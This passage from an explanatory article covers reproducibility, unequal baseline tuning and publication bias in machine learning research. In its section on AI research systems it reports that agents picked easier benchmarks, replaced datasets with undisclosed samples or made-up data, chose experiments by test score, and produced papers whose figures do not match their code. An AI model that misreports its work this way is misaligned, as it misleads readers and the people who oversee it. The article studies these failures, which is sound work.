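Rerunning Nora's code would repeat her data leak, and most successful reproductions in RECLAIM are open to the same problem. In 58 of the 73, the agent ran the paper's own main program, so any bug in that program also affected the reproduction. In one flaw found in the ICML challenge, padding tokens, the filler that programs add to make texts equally long, had distorted a paper's evaluation. Rerunning that evaluation would give the same distorted score, and a judge who compared only the numbers would mark the claim as verified.

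Reading a paper's code can catch errors that can't be found by running it. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues had an AI agent compare 100 random empirical papers with their code in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*. The agent could retrieve code for 87 of the papers. It raised 609 discrepancies, a median of 7 per paper, and rated 388 of them as medium or high severity. In many cases, the paper described a different procedure from the one in the code. Eleven researchers checked 120 of the findings and judged 1.7% incorrect and a further 8.3% trivial. Missing code was also common, and only 8% of the papers had code that the agent could find for every result it traced.

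A correct number can also fail to support a paper's conclusion. One RECLAIM paper introduces SharpZO, a way of adapting a model that links images and text, and claims that it improves on earlier methods. The agent's task was to reach 79.42% accuracy on a set of satellite images. Reaching that figure confirms SharpZO's score, but the claimed improvement also depends on how carefully the authors tuned the earlier methods, which this test doesn't examine.

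Reproduction also starts from what authors chose to publish, so it can't reveal results they left out, such as Nora's two losing datasets.

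## Controlled experiments: gains under equal tuning and selection by AI research systems

Testing SharpZO's claimed improvement would mean running the earlier methods too. In an equal-budget re-test, one team runs the old and new methods with the same data, number of seeds and amount of tuning. For Nora, that would mean spending two months on the baseline as well.

Equal tuning means putting the same effort into finding each method's best settings on validation data. Those settings may differ, since a learning rate, which controls how far a network adjusts at each step, can work well for one method and badly for another. A fair re-test tunes every method this way, then runs each one with several new seeds.

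### Early re-tests

In an early example, Melis and colleagues found that a well-tuned LSTM beat newer language models. In 2018 Lucic and colleagues compared generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic pictures. With enough tuning and restarts, most designs reached similar scores, and none consistently beat a version from 2014.

Henderson and colleagues (2018) studied reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. They ran one algorithm ten times, changing only the random seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The two groups' average learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, so even five seeds can be too few for a reliable comparison. Musgrave and colleagues (2020) re-tested methods for metric learning, which trains networks to place similar pictures close together. Papers had reported large gains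 over the years, but under equal conditions the gains were marginal at best.

### Reasoning models and a thirty-question exam

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, re-tested small language models that other teams had trained further to solve mathematics problems. Many teams started from R1-Distill, a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and trained it with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. A popular test was the 2024 AIME, an American school competition with 30 questions, so one more right answer raises a model's score by 3.3 percentage points.

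*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Small LLMs* (2025) reported that one of its Open-RS models scored 46.7% on this exam after about $42 of training, beating the 44.6% of OpenAI's o1-preview. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran three Open-RS models with ten seeds each on standard hardware and software, and tuned the answer-generation settings separately for each model. The three models averaged 28.9% to 31.3%, while R1-Distill averaged 28.7%. The originally reported score amounts to 14 of the 30 questions, and the Open-RS averages in the re-test amount to about 9.

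| Model | AIME 2024, % | AIME 2025, % |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill (starting model) | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 22.7 ± 5.6 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 24.7 ± 6.5 |
| II-Thought | 32.0 ± 5.9 | 24.0 ± 4.1 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |

The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations across the ten runs. DeepScaleR gained about 8 points on both exams, and Hochlehnert and colleagues judge it the only one of these models with a robust improvement.

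Hochlehnert and colleagues are a little harsh on some of the other models. In their summary chart, they compare each model's average with the spread of single runs of R1-Distill, but an average of ten runs varies only about a third as much as one run. STILL-3's 6-point lead on the 2024 exam is about 2.6 standard errors, so luck with seeds probably doesn't explain it, although they report no significant improvement. The lead falls below 2 points on the 2025 exam. LIMR, which started from a different model, gained 10 points on the 2024 exam and lost 0.9 on the 2025 one. Hochlehnert and colleagues attribute this pattern to overfitting, but each exam has only 30 questions, so luck in the questions could also contribute.

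It isn't clear how Open-RS got 46.7%. That score is two standard deviations above the re-test average even for the most variable of the three models, so a lucky seed alone is an unlikely explanation. Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, moved some models' scores by as much as 15 points. One Open-RS model's score varied by up to 8 points across five computer clusters, though some of that variation was probably luck. With ten seeds per cluster and a standard deviation of 6 points, luck alone would typically separate the best and worst clusters by 4 or 5 points.

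Hochlehnert and colleagues tested all the models in the same way but used them as released, so they can't say whether the same training recipes would do better with another seed. They did find some gains from reinforcement learning. In Oat-Zero, it raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH500, a set of 500 problems, from 64.3 to 79.4%, though the original developer's instruction-tuned version scored 82.9%. Gains from training on a stronger model's worked solutions held up better. OpenThinker scored 30.5% on the 2024 exam and 26.0% on the 2025 one, compared with 12.3 and 7.3% for the model it was trained from.

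### Ten rivals to AdamW

An optimiser is the rule that turns a network's errors into changes to its parameters. AdamW has long been the standard choice for language models. Several papers claim that a new optimiser is twice as fast, meaning it reaches the same quality with half the training data.

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared AdamW with ten other optimisers in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. For each optimiser, they began with settings close to those in its original paper and changed one at a time, keeping a change if it lowered the loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts text) by more than 0.003. They repeated this until no change helped, and did so for six combinations of model size and amount of data.

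That search took too much compute to repeat in bigger experiments, so for those they re-tuned only the settings whose best values had shifted with scale. For their largest models, with 1.2 billion parameters, they predicted the settings from a formula fitted to the smaller models. As a check, they ran a full search for AdamW at that size, and the predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best.

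They measured speed-up by estimating how much data AdamW would need to match a rival's loss, then dividing by the amount the rival used.

| Optimiser | Claimed speed-up over AdamW | Speed-up found by Wen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sophia | 2× | Not significant below 0.5 billion parameters |
| MARS, Cautious AdamW | 2× | Below 1.2× on average |
| Muon | 2× | At most 1.4×, falling to 1.1× at 1.2 billion parameters |
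| SOAP | 1.4× | At most 1.4×, falling to 1.1× at 1.2 billion parameters |

SOAP's original claim came closest to the re-test's result, and its paper was one of the few that had tuned AdamW independently. Muon and SOAP both adjust a layer's parameters together as a matrix, while AdamW adjusts each parameter separately. The matrix methods were consistently the fastest for small models, so part of the claimed progress was real.

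Even the remaining 1.1× speedup may not save any time. Wen and colleagues measured it by the amount of data needed, and matrix methods can need up to about 10% more computation per step, which would cancel a saving of that size. At 1.2 billion parameters and the largest amount of data, Muon had a lower loss than AdamW but didn't do better on ten ordinary benchmarks, averaging 66.98% to AdamW's 67.15%.

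The ranking of optimisers can also change late in training, when the learning rate falls, so a comparison made halfway through may identify the wrong one as best.

### How an ablation credits the wrong component

Many optimiser papers took AdamW's settings from the recipe OpenAI published for GPT-3 in 2020. When Wen and colleagues changed only the learning rate in that recipe for a model with 100 million parameters, AdamW became up to twice as fast. That speedup is as large as most of the gains claimed for new optimisers.

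Suppose AdamW with the old learning rate needs 4 billion tokens, or pieces of text, to reach a certain loss. With a better learning rate it needs 2 billion, and a carefully tuned new optimiser needs 1.8 billion. A paper that compares the new optimiser with the old recipe will report a speed-up of 2.2×. The authors may add an ablation, removing parts of the new optimiser one by one to show that each helps. But if they never give AdamW the better learning rate, readers can't see that tuning accounts for a factor of 2 and the new optimiser for only 1.1. This is a selective ablation, because the authors test the parts they invented and leave out the change that produced most of the speed-up.

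Unequal tuning can also make a new idea look worse than it is. In *A Controlled, Internally Audited Negative Result*, Aliyev and Rustamov (2026) built a detector for faked videos that looked for traces of forgery in image frequencies. It scored 3.66 points below a plain network. They had agreed in advance to stop if the detector did worse, but before accepting the result they audited their work and found eight defects, four of which were biased against the detector.

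Switching to the plain network's training recipe recovered 3.96 points, and the frequency components then made no detectable difference. Without the matched recipe, a reader might have concluded that frequency analysis does harm. When Aliyev and Rustamov reversed several of the recipe changes one at a time, only the change to a learning rate had a clear effect. They didn't tune the frequency components separately, so a small benefit remains possible. They also tested only one design, on a small network.

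### When careful re-tests disagree

*Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) disputes the decline to 1.1×. It found that Muon, SOAP and a related optimiser, Shampoo, stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters when researchers adjusted the settings correctly as the model grew. With the wrong scaling rule, the advantage quickly disappeared.

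Estimates of speed-up are very sensitive to tuning because a language model's loss falls slowly as compute increases. If loss is proportional to C^(−α), where C is compute and α is about 0.05, a 2% change in loss corresponds to roughly a 2% / 0.05 = 40% change in compute. A slightly poor learning rate can therefore cancel a 1.4× speed-up.

In another 2025 benchmark, Semenov and colleagues ranked MARS above Muon, the reverse of what Wen and colleagues found. Wen and colleagues attribute the difference mostly to batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each adjustment. Semenov and colleagues' most thoroughly tuned experiments used batches of at most 0.1 million tokens, while Wen and colleagues used at least 0.4 million. Even when each method gets an equal budget, researchers must choose a batch size, model size and search procedure, and each choice can favour a different method.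 Still, neither Wen and colleagues nor Qiu and colleagues found the twofold gain that earlier papers had claimed for Muon.

Wen and colleagues also fitted curves to their results and predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters, but later evidence counts against this. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), Khona, Vavre and colleagues trained models with up to 72 billion parameters at NVIDIA, some on trillions of tokens, and found that Muon and SOAP consistently beat AdamW. The advantage was clearest with very large batches, where AdamW deteriorated. Their study wasn't an equal-budget re-test, since they transferred learning rates between optimisers by matching the size of the updates. Qiu and colleagues consider a related matching rule incorrect for scaling Muon to wider networks. Still, matrix methods evidently keep their advantage in at least some large models.

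### Evidence that progress is real

Recht and colleagues, in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), collected new test images by following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could. Existing classifiers' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the version of the new test set designed to match the original most closely, but their ranking barely changed.

The top eleven models scored 0.5 to 0.8 points lower on an easier version of the new test set than on the old one. An answer counted as correct if the right label was among a model's five best guesses. No model moved more than one place in the ranking, which is within the margin of error. The gap between the best and worst of the eleven was 1.3 points on the old pictures and 1.4 on the new ones. If researchers had mostly been fitting quirks of the old test set, the gap should have shrunk and the order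 should have changed much more.

The ImageNet results differ from the AIME results partly because the old ImageNet test has 50,000 pictures and the exam has 30 questions. But Recht and colleagues tested only whether better models stay better on new pictures, not why they are better. Models can keep their ranking even if an improvement credited to a new layer came from tuning.

Defenders of the field can also argue that exaggerated claims do little lasting harm, because engineers try new methods and keep the ones that work. Muon is a good example. According to *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026), the large open mixture-of-experts models released since 2025 with published training recipes have adopted Muon over AdamW. These models use only part of the network for each token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes one of them and credits Muon with faster and more stable training. Most of the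 other optimisers with large claimed speed-ups had not been widely adopted when Wen and colleagues wrote. Adoption and re-testing both favoured a matrix method in this case.

Adoption doesn't correct the published number, since Muon can be worth using at a 1.4× speedup even though the claimed 2× was too high. New adopters also aren't always independent evidence. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), which presents a family of Portuguese language models, reports that its developers were encouraged partly by "anecdotal evidence from large-scale deployments". They ran a pilot on about 25 billion tokens and chose Muon because its training signals fluctuated less. The choice may have been sensible, but it adds little evidence about Muon's speed.

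Weak baselines can keep people from adopting a good method. Wen and colleagues argue that unfair comparisons undermine confidence in new optimisers, so engineers who have learned to ignore claims of a 2× speedup may also ignore a real speedup of 1.4×.

Some authors now run fairer comparisons themselves instead of waiting for an outside team to do so. *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* (2026), which introduces the optimiser FOAM, tuned learning rate and weight decay for AdamW and the other rivals in the same search as its own method. For the smallest model, the best learning rate found for Muon was ten times as high as AdamW's, so a shared setting would have been unfair to at least one of them. The paper also reports the spread of its results, with a loss of 3.370 ± 0.009 for AdamW and 3.305 ± 0.009 for SOAP, a gap much larger than the variation within either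 method.

### Two AI research systems on an invented task

AI agents can now run and write up their own experiments and reproduce other people's. An agent can try more variants in a night than a human researcher could in a month, which gives it more chances to pick a lucky result.

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Both use language models to plan a study, write and run the code, and draft a paper. Luo and colleagues invented a task so that the models couldn't recall solutions from their training data. A classifier has to learn a hidden rule about strings of coloured shapes, for example that a string is acceptable only if it has exactly three triangles and its fourth shape is red.

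To look for cherry-picked benchmarks, Luo and colleagues offered each system 20 datasets of increasing difficulty under random names and asked it to choose four. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82% of the runs where it made a choice. The AI Scientist v2 chose evenly across difficulty levels when it was given only the names. When it was also given the best previous score on each dataset, the share of its choices from the easiest group rose from 18% to 47%.

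The test for data leakage used deliberately wrong labels. If 20% of the test labels are wrong, a classifier that has learned the true rule should score about 80%, so a much higher score suggests that the system has seen the test answers. The AI Scientist v2 exceeded the expected limit in 5 of 20 runs and reported 100% in three of those five. But Luo and colleagues found no leak in the code. The system had replaced the dataset with a smaller sample or data it had made up, and its papers sometimes didn't mention this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two runs. Either problem would mislead a reader, but an undisclosed change of dataset needs a different remedy from a leak.

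To test for metric misuse, Luo and colleagues described two equally valid accuracy measures to the systems and corrupted the test labels so that one measure would look worse. When the instructions listed the shape-based measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it made the results look worse. A system trying to make its results look good would have switched measures in those ten runs. When the colour-based measure came first, Agent Laboratory usually reported both, but in 3 of 10 runs under one condition it reported only the one that looked better. Three runs are too few to suggest a deliberate strategy. The AI Scientist v2 often reported both measures and sometimes substituted others. Luo and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate misuse and conclude that the systems chose metrics arbitrarily.

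Luo and colleagues found that both systems select results by test score. Each system has a scoring step that decides which experiment to develop or report, and that step has access to the test results. The researchers took sets of five experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data, then reversed the order of the test scores and left everything else unchanged. If a system ignored test scores, its choices should have stayed the same.

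| Experiment chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation data | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation data | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Each percentage comes from 20 projects repeated ten times each, which is weaker evidence than 200 independent trials. The shifts are still too large to dismiss, especially for The AI Scientist v2. They show that test scores influence the choice, but not how much this inflates the results in an ordinary paper. An experiment with excellent validation results and a terrible test score is unusual, and a human researcher might also reject it, suspecting a bug or overfitting. In normal use, the inflation would depend on how many candidates the system tries and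 how much their scores vary, as in Roth's experiments.

### What an auditor can see

Luo and colleagues then tested whether a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect the four faults. For each fault, it examined 200 projects, half of which had the fault, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The model was right 51% of the time when given only the paper, and 74% when also given the logs and code. The biggest improvement was for data leakage, from 45.5% to 80%.

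Some faults rarely occurred naturally, so the researchers inserted them by hand, which may have made them easier or harder to find than real ones. Even with logs and code, the auditor also flagged 30% of the projects that didn't have the fault. If one project in ten had a given fault, an auditor with these error rates would flag about 35 of every 100 projects, and only about 8 of those would have the fault. Such an auditor is useful for deciding which projects a person should check, but too unreliable for rejecting papers automatically.

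Luo and colleagues recommend that conferences require logs and code with papers written by AI systems. This could make selective reporting easier to detect in those papers than in Nora's, because an automated system can save every run with almost no extra effort, while Nora may have no complete record of the runs she abandoned.

### Claims that don't match the code

In *FABSCORE*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues checked 144 papers written by AI systems, some with human help. A coding agent extracted 6,978 numerical results and figures, compared each with the paper's code, and ran the code where necessary. It verified 50.0% of them, couldn't settle 28.8%, and labelled 21.2% fabricated.

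"Fabricated" here means that the paper doesn't match its code or results, whatever the reason. The most common problem was using simulated or pre-written values for part of an experiment. Some cases were ordinary bugs or wrong formulas, but others were harder to excuse. One paper defined a success rate as the share of trials in which an agent reached its goal, but the code set the rate to 0.85 and added random noise. Another reported an effect of about 10 percentage points when its results file had 2.2.

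Fabrication rates varied widely between the sources of the papers:

| Source | Papers examined | Papers with at least one fabricated claim |
|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist, 2024 | 30 | 43.3% |
| MLR-Agent, 2025 | 30 | 50.0% |
| Agents4Science conference, accepted, 2025 | 27 | 59.3% |
| Agents4Science conference, rejected, 2025 | 27 | 81.5% |
| FARS, 2026 | 30 | 10.0% |

Agents4Science was a conference for papers with an AI system as the main author. Its accepted papers did better than its rejected ones, but with 27 in each group the difference could be due to chance. FARS, the newest system, had fabrications in only 0.4% of its individual claims. Chen and colleagues suggest that better models and a more elaborate design may explain this, but the systems also worked on different tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. The low figure still shows that a high fabrication rate isn't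 inevitable.

Human experts confirmed 142 of the 144 fabrications that the agent flagged in a sample of 30 papers. They didn't search for ones it had missed, so the true rate could be higher than 21.2%. But one pre-written value can affect dozens of results, so that figure overstates the number of separate faults. The study also had no comparison group of papers by human researchers. Iversen and colleagues found frequent mismatches between text and code in NeurIPS papers, though they counted them differently.

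Chen and colleagues found fabricated claims in the conference's papers, and the conference's AI reviewers had raised concerns about only 13.8% of them. Those reviewers worked mainly from the text, and most of the problems they noticed were contradictions within a paper. Checking the code would catch many of the rest, but it would not catch selection by test score.

AI systems may also inherit positive-results bias from the papers they read. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) defines a "null result gap" as the share of published hypotheses presented as successful minus the share that hold up. Chauhan estimates this gap at 56 percentage points in psychology (92% minus 36%), and argues that AI systems widen the distortion because they retrieve mostly supportive papers, summarise them too confidently and then favour ideas that sound novel. Chauhan assigns these steps multipliers of 1.4, 1.3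 and 1.2, for a combined multiplier of 2.18.

The mechanism is plausible, but the number is only an illustration. Chauhan based the multipliers loosely on research into publishing and language models, and did not measure them on a working research system. Multiplying the psychology gap by 2.18 gives 1.22, which can't be a difference between two shares because it exceeds 1, and Chauhan presents it only as an index. Researchers could test the mechanism by giving the same system two collections of papers, one with failed experiments and one without, and comparing how often it proposes ideas that have already failed.

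## Surveys and peer-review studies: why failed experiments go unpublished

A failed experiment can drop out of the literature at three points. The researcher may never write it up, reviewers may reject the paper, or readers may ignore it, which gives the next researcher less reason to write up a failed experiment. *Reproducibility* (2025) lists all three, but it relies on a 2017 article by Mlinarić and colleagues rather than on data from machine learning.

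Published papers can't show whether failed experiments go missing mainly because researchers don't write them up or because reviewers reject them. Suppose 100 sound experiments fail and nine of them appear in print. If researchers wrote up 33 and reviewers accepted 27% of those, most of the loss happened before review. If researchers wrote up 90 and reviewers accepted 10%, most of it happened during review. Gencoglu and colleagues also point out that researchers who hold back a failure may simply be responding to what editors prefer.

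### What researchers say they leave out

Bouthillier and Varoquaux (2020), in *Survey of machine-learning experimental methods at NeurIPS2019 and ICLR2020*, asked authors how they ran their experiments. About 36% of NeurIPS authors and 49% of ICLR authors replied. *Bayesian Optimization is Superior to Random Search for Machine Learning Hyperparameter Tuning* reports that the survey found tuned hyperparameters in 80% of the NeurIPS papers and 88% of the ICLR papers. In Varoquaux's summary, almost half of these authors tuned by hand, searches typically covered fewer than 50 training runs, and papers typically reported four results per model on each task. Most authors said they had also tuned their baselines, which is better than critics might expect, but the survey doesn't show how long they spent doing so.

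The survey went only to authors of published papers, so it can't count abandoned projects.

Researchers in other sciences have surveyed their colleagues about selective reporting. For psychology, *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* cites a 2012 survey of more than 2,000 people and gives rates of 67% for selective reporting and 54% for HARKing. In ecology, almost two in three respondents said they had reached statistical significance by reporting some findings and ignoring others, according to Times Higher Education's *Questionable techniques 'rife' in ecological research*. *Perspectives* remarked in 2021 that such a survey would be easy to run in machine learning, but nobody seems to have done so.

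The most useful figure on unwritten failures comes from social science. Franco and colleagues (2014) started from experiments funded by the US National Science Foundation instead of from publications, so they could include experiments that were never published. Researchers had never written up roughly two thirds of the null results, as Lee (2026) notes in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*. Repeating this in machine learning would require a list of projects drawn up before their results were known, such as a register of computing-time grants.

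### Two committees, the same papers

Cortes and Lawrence chaired NeurIPS 2014 and sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees, an experiment they describe in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the experiment at NeurIPS 2021 with five times as many papers and described it in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023).

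| | NeurIPS 2014 | NeurIPS 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Neither committee accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Split decisions expected from random choice | 37.5% | 35.1% |

In both years, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the responsible chairs about the split decisions, the chairs called the paper borderline in 48% of their answers and conceded that the other committee was right in only 7%. The committees agreed much more on weak papers, as only 15% of the papers that one committee rejected would have been accepted by the other. Some authors responded only to the more favourable set of reviews, which may have distorted the comparison.

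Newer estimates from ICLR are less reassuring, although they come from a statistical model rather than duplicate committees. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, fitted their model to the ratings reviewers gave before any discussion. They estimate that fresh reviewers would have kept 56% of the accepted papers in 2023 and 47% in 2027. They attribute most of the latest decline to fewer reviews per paper and a coarser rating scale.

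None of this shows a bias against negative results, which would mean that reviewers in general mark down papers that report them. Inconsistent reviewing means only that a paper's fate depends on who happens to read it. Reviewers can also be consistent and still choose badly, as Cortes and Lawrence illustrate by imagining two committees that agree because both accept papers for having many references.

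Bias against negative results can make reviewing look more consistent. Suppose two committees each accept 25% of positive papers and 5% of equally good negative ones, choosing independently and at random within each group. They will disagree on 37.5% of the positive papers but only 9.5% of the negative ones. Resubmission also helps much less against bias than against bad luck. At these rates, a positive paper submitted to three conferences has a 58% chance of being accepted by at least one, while a negative paper has a 14% chance.

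Statistical models of review scores also cannot separate a paper's quality from a preference that all its reviewers share. Cortes and Lawrence attribute about half of the variation in adjusted scores to opinions peculiar to one reviewer, and treat what reviewers share as objective quality. Arbuzov and colleagues likewise define quality as whatever a paper's reviewers share. If all reviewers liked papers that beat the state of the art, that preference would count as quality in both models.

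### Do reviewers mark down negative results?

One way to test whether reviewers favour positive results is to send them two versions of a paper, identical except that the method beats the baselines in one and loses to them in the other. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment on machine learning reviewers. Jung, Pyeon and Heo (2025), in *What Drives Paper Acceptance?*, analysed more than 28,000 ICLR submissions and linked acceptance to clear writing, early submission and active replies to reviewers, but they did not examine whether the new method beat its baselines.

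*Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) found that a paper's overall rating correlates more strongly with its contribution score than with its soundness score. This would hurt careful reports of failed experiments if reviewers consider failures a small contribution, but the correlation doesn't show that they do.

Purkayastha, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LazyReview A Dataset for Uncovering Lazy Thinking in NLP Peer Reviews*, collected superficial reasons that reviewers give for criticising language-processing papers. One reviewer noted that results with and without transfer learning (reusing a model trained on another task) overlapped, and added, "This is not surprising." The reviewing guidelines warn against this objection, because a result can seem obvious in hindsight even if nobody had shown it before. This is only one reviewer's comment, and the dataset can't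 show whether reviewers dismiss null results more often than positive ones.

Even a mild preference could decide many cases, because ratings cluster near the acceptance threshold. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) estimates that about 30% of ICLR 2026 decisions would flip if one randomly chosen reviewer changed their rating by one level.

To correct for such a preference, Lipton and Steinhardt suggest that reviewers give more credit to a paper that reports a simple idea that works and two that don't than to a paper that bundles the three ideas and shows the same gain. Reviewers who follow the usual habits may find the bundled paper more impressive.

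Low scores also prompt authors to withdraw their papers. Arbuzov and colleagues report that authors withdrew a quarter of the papers reviewed for ICLR 2025, including 56% of those in the lowest-scoring tenth. Nobody knows how many of the withdrawn papers reported negative results. Rejected papers may also be published elsewhere, and the 2014 NeurIPS chairs later traced more than a third of the conference's rejections to other high-quality venues.

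### What readers reward

There is even less evidence on whether readers favor positive results. A fair test would compare citations of positive and negative papers of similar quality, but no such study appears to exist in machine learning. Cortes and Lawrence found that reviewers' scores did not predict citations for the 414 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2014, but they did not separate positive from negative results.

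Some negative results have been very influential. In 1994 Bengio and colleagues analysed why recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time, struggle to learn long-range patterns, and that work led to the LSTM. The discovery of adversarial examples, images altered very slightly so that a network misreads them, started a line of research. Both findings revealed failures in methods that people already used. Karl and colleagues distinguish such findings from new methods that fail to beat existing ones, and believe that papers about the latter have a lower standing. Nora's failed layer belongs to this second group, and it has no users to warn. Two famous successes are also weak evidence of how readers treat the average negative result.

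Lee argues that ignoring failures used to make sense because finding a relevant one took more work than repeating the experiment. Language models have now made the search easy. Failures can also be useful as training data. In chemistry, Toniato and colleagues improved a model's predictions by including failed reactions. Lee concedes that the wider argument is untested, and that researchers will still feel pressure to produce successes unless hiring committees give credit for published failures.

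### Accepting a study before its results exist

In a registered report, researchers submit their question, hypotheses and methods to a journal before running the study. Reviewers can ask for changes, and if the journal accepts the plan, it publishes the paper whatever the outcome. Medicine's trial registries, by contrast, record that a study exists but don't guarantee publication.

In psychology, Scheel and colleagues (2021) found positive results in 96% of 152 ordinary papers and 44% of 71 registered reports. The gap is far too large to be chance, but researchers chose their format, so the format may not explain all of it. They may save registered reports for risky ideas or for repeating findings they doubt, and both would produce more negative results. Reviewers may also prevent some false positives by improving a design before the study begins.

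A rough calculation suggests that missing studies are only part of the explanation. If ordinary studies also succeeded 44% of the time and every success were published, there would be about 186 negative studies alongside the 146 positive papers. Only six negative studies were published, so 97% would be missing. Franco and colleagues found that researchers never wrote up about two thirds of null results. Journals reject some of the rest, but selective reporting within published papers and differences in the questions studied probably also contribute to the gap.

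Machine learning has tried preregistration only on a small scale, mainly at workshops, including one at NeurIPS. None seems to have produced a comparison like Scheel's. *Perspectives* acknowledges that a researcher can't easily predict which hyperparameters will work, and suggests registering the search procedure instead. Early review could also catch a bad design before anyone pays for the computing. But a small experiment may take only a night, and a conference would struggle to tell whether an author had run it before submitting the plan.

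Karl and colleagues propose a compromise in which reviewers first judge a version of the paper without results, then see the full paper before the final decision. This would suit a fast-moving field because authors could run their experiments first. But it would protect negative results less than a registered report does, since authors would know the outcome before deciding whether to submit, and reviewers could still reject the paper after seeing the results.

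### Where researchers can publish failures

Several outlets invite negative results. NeurIPS has hosted a workshop called I Can't Believe It's Not Better!, and the latest call for papers from the Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP (2026) covers faulty evaluation metrics, contaminated test data and unforeseen behaviour by AI agents. However, Karl and colleagues note that an online journal for negative results has become mostly inactive, and that nobody followed up a 2011 special issue on unexpected results.

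NeurIPS has added a negative-results category to its main programme, and NeurIPS (2026) gives two papers as examples. One proved that several reasonable definitions of a fair risk score can't all hold at once, and the other showed that the accepted explanation of why neural networks perform well on new data was inadequate. Both changed how researchers thought about a general question, and neither reported a new method that did worse than its baseline.

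The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) has a lower standard for importance. It judges papers on whether the evidence supports the claims and whether some of its readers would be interested, and it doesn't require a new method to beat the best existing one. A paper reporting a negative result can meet both criteria. It can also reach a conference audience, since NeurIPS is presenting 64 TMLR papers this December.

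Many failures don't need their own paper. Karl and colleagues suggest a short section or appendix on what didn't work, as in an influential 2018 paper by Redmon and Farhadi. They would encourage these sections but not give papers higher marks for including them, because authors might then invent "fake failures". They also want competition winners to list their failed attempts, since a winner whose paper is already guaranteed a place has little to lose by admitting them.

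### When a failed run is informative

Karl and colleagues argue that publishing more failures would save duplicated work and make researchers more willing to try unusual ideas. They disclose that reviewers have rejected some of their papers for uncompetitive results. They don't want negative results to make up most of the literature, and agree that the average paper with a performance gain is probably more useful than the average paper without one.

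The most serious objection to publishing failed experiments is that a failure may show only that the researcher tuned the method badly or made a coding error. Aliyev and Rustamov's detector for faked videos, for example, looked worse than a plain network until they trained it with the same recipe. Karl and colleagues reply that a positive result may equally depend on a lucky setting or a convenient dataset, so reviewers should demand careful experiments in both cases.

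This reply works for comparisons. Claiming that a new method beats a baseline implies that no reasonable tuning would make the baseline match it, and the optimiser re-tests showed how often authors get this wrong. But the objection still has force when the question is only whether a method can work at all, because one sound success is enough to show that it can, whereas a failure rules out only the setting tested.

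How much we can learn from a failed experiment depends on how thoroughly the researchers searched for settings that work. If one setting in ten would make the method work, five random tries will miss all the good ones 59% of the time, but 50 tries will miss them only 0.5% of the time. If only one setting in a hundred works, 50 tries will still miss it about 60% of the time, though few people may want a method that sensitive to its settings. Authors therefore need to report which settings they searched and how many they tried.

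Lee sorts failed experiments into flawed ones, sound ones that found no effect, and ones where nobody can tell which happened. When a poorly tuned method fails, the result usually belongs in the third group. A negative result is informative if people had reason to expect success, the experiment could have detected a worthwhile gain, and the authors have shown that bad tuning and bugs are unlikely explanations. To help rule out bugs, authors can release their code and show that an established method performs as expected when run with it. Karl and colleagues also want authors to explain why the method failed, or at least offer a reasoned guess.

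They add that an obvious failure is rarely worth a paper. That seems right for a crowded conference, but favoring surprising failures creates a new selection problem. The more reason people had to expect an experiment to succeed, the more likely a reported failure is to come from a mistake, so these results need especially careful checking.

Nora's failure could be informative. Her five runs average 81.5%, and the 95% interval for variation between seeds runs from about 80.8 to 82.1%. If the published baseline of 81.8% is accurate, she can rule out an improvement of much more than 0.3 points with her settings and these test pictures. Another team could use that limit to decide whether her layer is worth trying.

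## Case reports: what happens when a published result is wrong

Outsiders can't see a failed experiment that nobody writes up, but they can check a claim in a published paper. When someone finds that a claim is wrong, the response depends on the authors, the conference and the kind of error. One unusually well-documented dispute concerns min-p, a method for choosing a language model's next word.

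### What min-p does

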